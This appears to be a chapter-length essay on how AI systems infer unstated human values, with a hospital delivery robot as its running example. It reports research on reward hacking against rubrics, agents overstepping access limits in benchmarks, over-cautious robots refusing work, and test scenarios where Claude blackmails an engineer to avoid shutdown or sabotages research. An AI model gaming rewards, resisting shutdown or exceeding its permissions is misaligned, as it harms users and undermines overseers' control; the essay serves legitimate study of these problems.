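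The proof assumes the expert is the best possible, which Zhang and colleagues do not expect to hold exactly in practice. Suppose a goods lift would shorten the detour from eight steps to six, but the porters have never heard of it. A simulated trip by lift returns 4, which beats the porters' 2, so the method would forbid that route if the simulation found it. It would also forbid the robot to search patients' records for clues about which lifts are busy. That would protect the patients' privacy, but only because the porters had never saved steps that way.

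## Treating the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

A robot can learn from the reward function a person writes, much as it can learn from a porter's detour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. Designers settle on a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations but very weak evidence about anything absent from them.

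Suppose a supplier wrote the hospital robot's reward for a laboratory building with no wards. The reward has no penalty for waking patients, but even a heavy one would not have changed the robot's routes in that building. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that the supplier didn't care about patients' sleep.

### From one reward to many

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries, steps and wakings. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that express what the designer really wants, and M̃ the environment the designer had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals the robot produces in M̃ when it follows the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer's choice as

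$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they would truly value in the environment they had in mind. As in the model of the porters' choices, a higher β means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

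P(w*) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w* before it saw the written reward. Z̃(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so dividing by it compares the designer's choice with the alternatives.

In the laboratory building, every route has zero wakings, so the weight on wakings is always multiplied by zero in the formula. The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's prior for that weight. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to 0, −3 and −5, those probabilities remain equal.

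The answer changes if the designer wrote the same reward for the hospital itself. Suppose the designer had to choose among those three weights and knew that the robot would take the route with the highest return. Weights of 0 and −3 send the robot through the ward, while −5 sends it around. At β = 5, the probability that the true weight is −5 drops from a third to less than 1%, because a designer with that true weight would almost certainly have written a reward that led to the detour. The other two weights remain almost equally likely.

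So the robot needs an accurate record of what the designer considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also treats as known the set of rewards the designer could have chosen and the robot's behaviour under each. If the supplier's records wrongly show that the robot was tested on wards, the robot will infer that nobody minds waking patients.

Computing Z̃ exactly requires working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written, which is rarely feasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test two approximations. One sums the terms for a random sample of rewards. The other sums over routes instead of rewards, which turns the problem into inference from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the designer's environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

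### Doubt needs caution

The robot now has three possible rewards and must pick one route.

| Weight on waking patients | Through the ward | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| −3 | 3 | 2 |
| −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.33 | 2 |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 |

A robot that maximises expected reward goes through the ward. Its uncertainty about the reward does not affect the choice, because averaging over several rewards is the same as following the single average reward, which here has a weight of about −2.67. To avoid waking the patients, the robot must also be cautious about what it does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample possible rewards and choose the plan whose worst return across the sample is highest, which here is the detour around the ward.

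This rule can be very sensitive to unlikely rewards. In the case where −5 had a probability below 1%, a sample of 100 rewards would still include it about half the time, and the robot would then take the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) includes a milder option, which favours plans whose reward varies little across the possibilities. If the robot subtracts k standard deviations from each plan's average reward, it takes the detour once k exceeds about 0.65. The designer then has to choose k, which in effect means choosing how much weight to give the patients' sleep.

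A cautious robot's choice also depends on what it compares its options with. If it measures every return relative to the ward route, the detour is 4 points worse, 1 point worse or 1 point better. The detour's worst case is then −4, while the ward route scores 0 by definition, so the robot now takes the ward route and wakes the patients, even though its uncertainty is the same. Choosing by expected reward avoids this problem, because subtracting the same amount from both options doesn't change which has the higher average.

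Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the starting state and the average feature totals from the designer's environment. The averages worked best in a preliminary comparison, but the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Choosing a baseline for impact penalties posed much the same problem.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The simulated designer does not account for lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so it has no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. The experiment compares how often the robot enters a lava square when it uses inverse reward design and when it takes the written reward literally.

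In two easier versions, the robot has ready-made terrain detectors. One version introduces lava, whose reward weight made no difference in training. The other gives the robot two sensors whose readings always matched in training but differ on lava, which one sensor classifies as the target and the other as grass. The robots that used inverse reward design largely avoided the lava in both versions, and in the second they went to the target that both sensors identified.

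The harder versions have no lava detector. Each square produces 50 numbers that depend on its terrain, and the designer intends a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted this reward to 1,000 sample observations, inverse reward design still helped the robot avoid lava. Many rewards that penalise lava's unusual readings were as consistent with the designer's choice as the written reward was, so a cautious robot kept away from it.

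When the designer instead trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and rewarded the labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had given lava a familiar label before the robot began to reason about the reward. A hospital robot whose vision software labels everything "corridor", "lift" or "office" could have the same problem, because the software might label a ward "corridor".

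The result from the version without a lava detector is the most encouraging for omitted values, because nobody had listed the danger in any form. But it comes from a small simulated world with a simulated designer who makes simple, unsystematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with real designers for future work.

### Staying unsure and asking

A designer's written reward does not have to be the last evidence the robot receives. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make the reward at each step depend on what both of them do:

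$$R_{t+1}=R_\theta(s_t,h_t,a_t)$$

Here sₜ is the state, hₜ is the person's action and aₜ is the assistant's action. The person and the assistant both try to maximise the expected return. The assistant cannot observe θ, but everything the person does is evidence about it. The assistant can therefore gain by watching the person, asking them questions and accepting their corrections.

The hospital robot could ask a nurse how bad it would be to wake the ward. The table gives the gain from a truthful answer, without accounting for the time the question takes.

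| Equally likely weights | Best route without asking | Average return without asking | Average return after asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −3, −5 | Ward | 3.33 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 0, −3, −20 | Detour | 2 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

If asking a question takes one step, which loses 1 point, a robot that maximises expected reward asks only in the second case. The strictly cautious robot never asks, because the worst possible answer would still send it on the detour after wasting a step. A designer who wants a robot to be cautious and still ask questions therefore needs a milder rule than planning for the worst case.

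The same reasoning can give a robot a motive to let people stop it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the argument that if a robot is unsure what people want and treats their decision to shut it down as evidence, keeping the off switch working can serve its own goal. Suppose the possible weights are 0, −3 and −20, and the robot heads for the ward, where a nurse who knows the true weight stops it only when going on would do net harm. The average return is (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3, compared with 2 for the detour and about −1.7 for a robot that ignores the nurse. The advantage depends on the nurse knowing the true weight and acting before the robot opens the door.

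Solving these games exactly is usually infeasible, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Laidlaw and colleagues made progress in a version of Minecraft where the assistant helps a person build a house without knowing the design. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Their system learns to predict the design and the person's next moves, and uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

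An assistant that only watches may still misread people. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go on the side, while the other shape allows it on the side or on top. If the robot assumes that people ignore its presence, it will treat a block on the side as only twice as likely when the person wants the first shape as when they want the second. A robot that began more than two-thirds sure that the person wanted the second shape will therefore go on to build it, whatever the person does.

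They address this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. They prove that, in a limited class of games, the robot can then identify the goal in one step. Other researchers have worried that the assumption makes the robot too dependent on people behaving that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

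### Values missing from the hypotheses

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the robot considers many possible weights for deliveries, steps and wakings but none for privacy. It can then read patients' records to predict which lifts are busy, and neither caution nor a nurse's answer about noise will make it stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that they cannot expect their method to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

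Defenders answer that the prior should be very broad. Stuart Russell proposes giving some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference. In practice, a designer can define rewards over raw observations, as in the harder lava test, instead of over a list of concepts. This works well for harms that look unfamiliar to the robot, but less well for privacy, since a medical record may look like any other file.

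*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If one patient's sleep and another patient's medicine cannot be compared, no weight on waking patients is the true one. A defender can reply that it is still sensible to choose a plan that does well under every reasonable weight. That would justify some decisions, but not when reasonable weights favor different plans and every plan does badly under at least one of them.

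### Caution that stops useful work

A broad set of hypotheses also gives a cautious robot more possible losses to avoid. Suppose the quiet corridor has a carpet, which the laboratory building lacked, and the robot considers it possible that driving on carpet loses 3 points. The detour's worst return falls from 2 to −1, while the ward's is still 1, so the robot drives through the ward and wakes the patients. If it also considers it possible that waking patients loses 20 points, it refuses the job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold," as well as bad ones.

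They propose using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. One question about the carpet would restore the detour. The Minecraft assistant is also some evidence that an unsure system can be useful. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward. Separating prediction from action largely fixed this. But that assistant maximised expected reward in a game where a player can remove a misplaced block, and a robot that deprives patients of a night's sleep can't undo the harm.

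Questions also take up people's time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* points out that an agent could avoid every unauthorised change by always asking, so SABENCH measures unnecessary questions too. In an assistance game, the assistant weighs this burden like any other loss of reward, and can spread it over the time an answer holds. In the first row of the table above, one answer gains a third of a point per delivery, so the robot makes up for the lost step if the answer holds for more than three nights.

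Language models seem to need training to strike this balance. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards the model for asking only when a query is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. These tests concern missing task details more than unstated ethical limits.

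### Do language models already read requests this way?

A language model starts with a much broader prior than the hospital robot. Its training data includes many accounts of people's concerns about sleep, privacy and embarrassment, so a user need not list them. The model may still fail to apply that knowledge when it acts.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple, but the right response depends on something the agent can discover by exploring the simulated environment. For example, a user who asks the agent to free up space by deleting old documents wants to keep current work and anything without a backup. A model passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, though it met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario.

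The 48.3% figure does not describe everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios to make them harder and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. They also did not let agents ask questions. Some scenarios test thoroughness more than ethics. In one, two people share a pair of earphones and the agent must switch the sound to mono. About half the scenarios concern privacy or irreversible harm, and the best scores in those categories were also 50% or less. When an agent failed a scenario after meeting some criteria, and could have found the information it was missing, a common cause was that it acted without looking for it.

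Results for slightly newer models were similar. The leaderboard on Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* page, dated March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 43.9%. With margins of nearly seven points either way, these figures do not establish a clear order, but they suggest that the low scores were not only due to choosing scenarios that the older models had failed.

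In tests from October 2026, *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between more recent models. It gave agents 110 ordinary office requests with unstated limits. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent should keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each model tried every task five times, and stopping to ask counted as safe.

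| Model | Tasks with no unsafe action in five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

This is a strict standard. An agent that behaved safely on 90% of attempts, independently each time, would pass only 59% of tasks. The initial tasks were also ones on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's lead is large, and it also leads on *EnigmaForge* (2026), which tests whether a model acts correctly on a problem that nobody has stated. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22.0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for working out the facts, so a model can evidently know the relevant facts and still not act on them.

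Models also seldom ask for clarification, the remedy that assistance games recommend. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks, each with full instructions and in versions that left something vague or missing. When the limits on what agents could access were vague, they completed the task almost as often as before, but their compliance with the intended limits fell from 98.7% to 46.6%. Some of these violations are understandable, because in one vague version the tool descriptions presented the forbidden files as useful for the final submission. Still, with three of the four software frameworks that ran the models, agents asked a question in only about one in ten of the incomplete tasks. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports similar behavior in research agents, which may answer a different question when given an incomplete one, usually without mentioning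 that anything was missing.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games directly. One model would play a user with a hidden task description, the assistant would talk to that user over several turns, and a judge model would score the outcome against the description. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would not rely on the user's opinion. But the judge would score only what the description contained, so if the description's writer forgot about privacy, the assistant would gain nothing by asking about it.

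## Using written principles and rubrics as the reward

Developers can give a judge model general principles in ordinary language, such as "respect people's privacy", instead of a description of one task, and use its verdicts as the reward. Language models already encode a good deal about what people mind, so a short phrase can cover cases that its writer never considered. For example, a hospital that asked for "consideration towards patients" might not need a separate rule against disturbing their sleep.

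### From principles to checklists

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known early method of this kind. It uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, and has two stages. In the first, a language model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises each answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a preference model on these choices and use its score as the reward. A model does the harm labelling that paid crowdworkers did in Safe RLHF, but people still write the principles, and someone has to decide whose to use.

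In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used narrower principles in a method called rule-based rewards. Developers write short statements that can be true or false of an answer, such as "the refusal judges the user". A language model checks each statement, and a weighted sum of the results goes into the reward.

A rubric takes this further by giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution is more general because it sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt.

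Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge model finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria that describe good features have positive weights, and those that describe bad features have negative weights. The result lies between 0 and 1.

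Suppose the hospital scores its robot's deliveries this way.

| Criterion | Weight | Through the ward | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the medicines | 5 | yes | yes |
| Arrives within five steps | 3 | yes | no |
| Records the delivery | 2 | yes | yes |
| Wakes a patient | −5 | yes | no |
| **Reward with all four criteria** | | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| **Reward without the last one** | | 1.00 | 0.70 |

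If the writer forgets the last criterion, the robot wakes the patients, just as it did under the original task reward. The judge model may contain the information that patients need sleep, but its answers to the other three questions cannot reflect that. A single broad question about consideration would let the judge use this information, but its verdicts would be harder to predict and check. Splitting a principle into precise criteria therefore brings back some of the risk of omission that the principle had removed.

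### The claim that reward engineering is ending

Language models can also write the reward function itself. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that designing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, at least for systems where several agents work together. Designers would describe in words what they want, and a language model would turn the description into code and revise the code based on how the agents behave.

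Their main evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. The tasks involved skills such as walking and handling objects. They test whether a generated reward teaches the stated skill, but provide little evidence about whether it protects anything the description left out.

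Su and colleagues present a position and propose experiments to test it. They concede that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources or keeping out of each other's way, and that a model might write an unsafe reward that looks plausible. In the hospital, a language model asked to reward "quick and considerate" deliveries would probably account for the patients' sleep, but it could still make the penalty for disturbing it too small.

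### When a better rubric score means a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most direct test of what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One model acted as verifier during training, and three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the results.

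Verifier mistakes can raise a rubric score without any real improvement. To measure this, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. A hospital verifier might likewise mark "warns the nurse and waits for a reply" as met when the robot sent a warning but drove on without waiting.

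A score can also rise because the rubric is incomplete, and a better verifier does not fix that. The researchers had the three judges compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained using the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges without rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

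| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained model learned to cover more topics, but it made more mistakes, and its answers grew to about 2.8 times their original length. As in the recommendation example, the proxy kept rising after the qualities it did not capture had begun to fall. The science model trained with the strong verifier came closest to avoiding this, but the judges without rubrics preferred its answers on only 37.6% of prompts.

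The contrast between 85.8% and 78.4% is a little less stark than it looks, because the judges with and without rubrics in effect applied different standards. Those without rubrics had detailed instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those with rubrics did not check as closely for mistakes, so some of the reversal must come from this difference. Still, penalizing errors this way is reasonable for medical advice, and incorrect claims did increase during training, according to a separate count.

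### Why things to avoid are harder to list

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check that something is absent or that a claim is true had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

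Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten topics mentioned and one point for avoiding false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers four topics scores 5/11, or 0.45. A long answer that covers seven topics but gets one dangerously wrong scores 7/11, or 0.64. The long answer scores higher because a false claim loses only one point, the same as omitting a topic.

The researchers say the imbalance arises because a writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound too sure of itself. The way rubrics are made probably adds to this. The criteria in the training collection are generated from reference answers, which show the facts a good answer includes but not the mistakes it avoids. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the share for absence and accuracy is 22.5%. That is still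 a minority, but it suggests that the imbalance comes partly from how the rubrics are made.

A general prohibition can replace a long list of specific ones. "Contains no false claims" is as short as "mentions side effects" but much harder to check, because the judge has to assess every claim in the answer rather than look for one item. So a rubric writer who wants reliable verdicts has a reason to prefer criteria that require the answer to include something.

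This matters for ethical constraints because many of them are prohibitions. Even the safety criteria in these rubrics are often met by including something, so a model can satisfy them by adding a standard warning to an otherwise unchanged answer. The experiment measured the quality of answers and did not test ethical limits, so it supports conclusions about ethics only by analogy.

The researchers compared results with and without rubrics only on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters only to study errors by the weak verifier, and they ran each setting once. They also show only that presence criteria, length and errors rose together. To test the cause, they would need to give prohibitions more weight and train again, which they leave for later work.

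### Stopping early and dropping criteria

The simplest fix is to stop training before the damage sets in. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without it. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing around when the three judges' rubric scores peaked, while the verifier's score kept climbing.

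The signal can indicate a faulty verifier but not a faulty rubric, because it compares the model with its own attempts to follow the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead try to make the rubric harder to exploit. At every training step, their method removes a random part of each rubric and scores answers on what remains. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer earns a reward every time. Because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, the method scores all of them on the same remaining criteria.

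They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure progress on separate benchmarks. The table gives Sonnet's scores for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
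| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduces the late decline but does not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than dropout achieved late in training. Finding that peak takes a stronger judge, which is about 20 times as expensive to run. The gains from dropout varied with model size, and the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions when half the criteria were dropped.

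Randomly dropping criteria works poorly when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear structure and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. *Rubric Dropout* therefore includes a version that groups similar criteria and drops each group together, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge.

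Neither version can supply a missing value. If the hospital's rubric does not mention patients, no part of it does either.

### Rewriting the rubric

Adding a value means changing the rubric's contents. One approach is to write new criteria during training, because a model may develop bad habits that nobody could have foreseen. Some methods do this by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into criteria. But a comparison can reveal a fault only if one of the answers lacks it. Once every run of the hospital robot goes through the ward, comparing two runs will not produce a criterion about the patients. Shan and Shao also warn that when the rubric and the model change together, they can reinforce each other's errors, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

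Another approach, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to find and repair gaps in a rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses reward and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

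A successful attack on the hospital's three-criterion rubric would be a delivery through the ward, which scores 1.00. The repair would add the missing criterion about waking patients. This is close to what a careful designer would do by hand, and it uses the judge model's broad knowledge to find the gap.

In a test on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, those from the best existing method 74.0%, and the repaired ones 77.1%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

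When the researchers trained three small models on the competing rubrics, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models were not just padding their answers. This evidence about reward hacking is indirect because *Rubric Armor*, unlike the dropout experiments, does not track the gap between rubric score and quality over a long training run. On a set of safety questions, accuracy with the repaired rubrics was less than two points above the already high 89.9% achieved with rubrics written in one attempt.

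The method relies on the attacker and the judge, rather than the rubric's writer, to catch omissions. That is probably an improvement for something as familiar as sleep. The method helps less with a harm that the judge does not recognise as serious, because an attack that the judge dismisses leads to no repair.

### Teaching reasons instead of scoring cases

All these repairs still depend on a person or model thinking of the right criterion. A model that understands why certain conduct is wrong might instead apply that reason to cases no criterion covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

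The researchers used fictional situations in which a model has a goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. They then trained it on examples of good conduct in similar situations.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
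|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model does not take the bait | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples that showed only good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons produced most of the improvement. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons, because the researchers obtained the better examples by instructing the model to be open, honest and respectful of rules, which may have changed the examples in other ways.

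Another set of training examples looked nothing like the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens in the last row, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. Before training, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

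The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although neither dealt with blackmail.

These results are the best evidence so far that a written principle can protect something its author did not list. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage it, and they say developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution. Their improvements survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour. It did not test what would happen if a model learned to protect patients' sleep and was then trained on a reward that gives four points more for waking them.

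### How far the lessons carry

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported less encouraging results two months earlier, from an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to solve mathematics and coding problems.

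The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent. On one conversational test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs even did better than the one that had read about good ones.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used a single published set of documents about AI safety scenarios, while Anthropic's documents covered Claude's intended character more broadly. OpenAI also left out ordinary safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The use of reasons in Anthropic's documents is unlikely to fully explain the different results, since OpenAI's documents also explained why each AI had chosen as it did.

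Anthropic's view has since become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises one team's experience rather than a new experiment, but it comes from the company with the most favourable published results. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes it harder to tell whether a model is acting on the admirable reasons it gives.

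### Prohibitions that fade during a conversation

A developer can put a principle in a model's instructions instead of training it into the model. This is quick and needs no reward, but the model has to keep following the instruction as the conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models do.

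In a scripted session, a model investigated a software fault. Early on, it read a file with eight rules about the form of its replies. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the script prompted the model for a detailed report, and a program checked which rules the report followed.

One model, Mistral Large 3, followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Gamage mainly attributes the decline to the growing amount of text, which reduces the model's attention to the original rules. Gamage also considers whether the model keeps including the incident number because its earlier reports contain examples to copy, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves no such example.

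The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The same model also became less consistent in following a ban on code blocks, but it almost always followed bans on the word "however" and on the first person. Qwen 3.5 stopped following the ban on bullet points even faster, but it also broke one of the requirements more than half the time. Gemma 4 followed nearly every rule throughout. Adherence fell most for a rule against something models habitually do in long reports, so the strength of the habit may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition.

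None of the eight rules concerned ethics, and Gamage leaves rules such as "never reveal a password" to later work. Models may follow those more consistently, because their training usually supports them. A rule specific to one hospital, such as an instruction at the start of a shift not to open patients' files, would have no such training behind it. Gamage recommends repeating the rules every few turns, but for medical records it would be safer not to give the system access.
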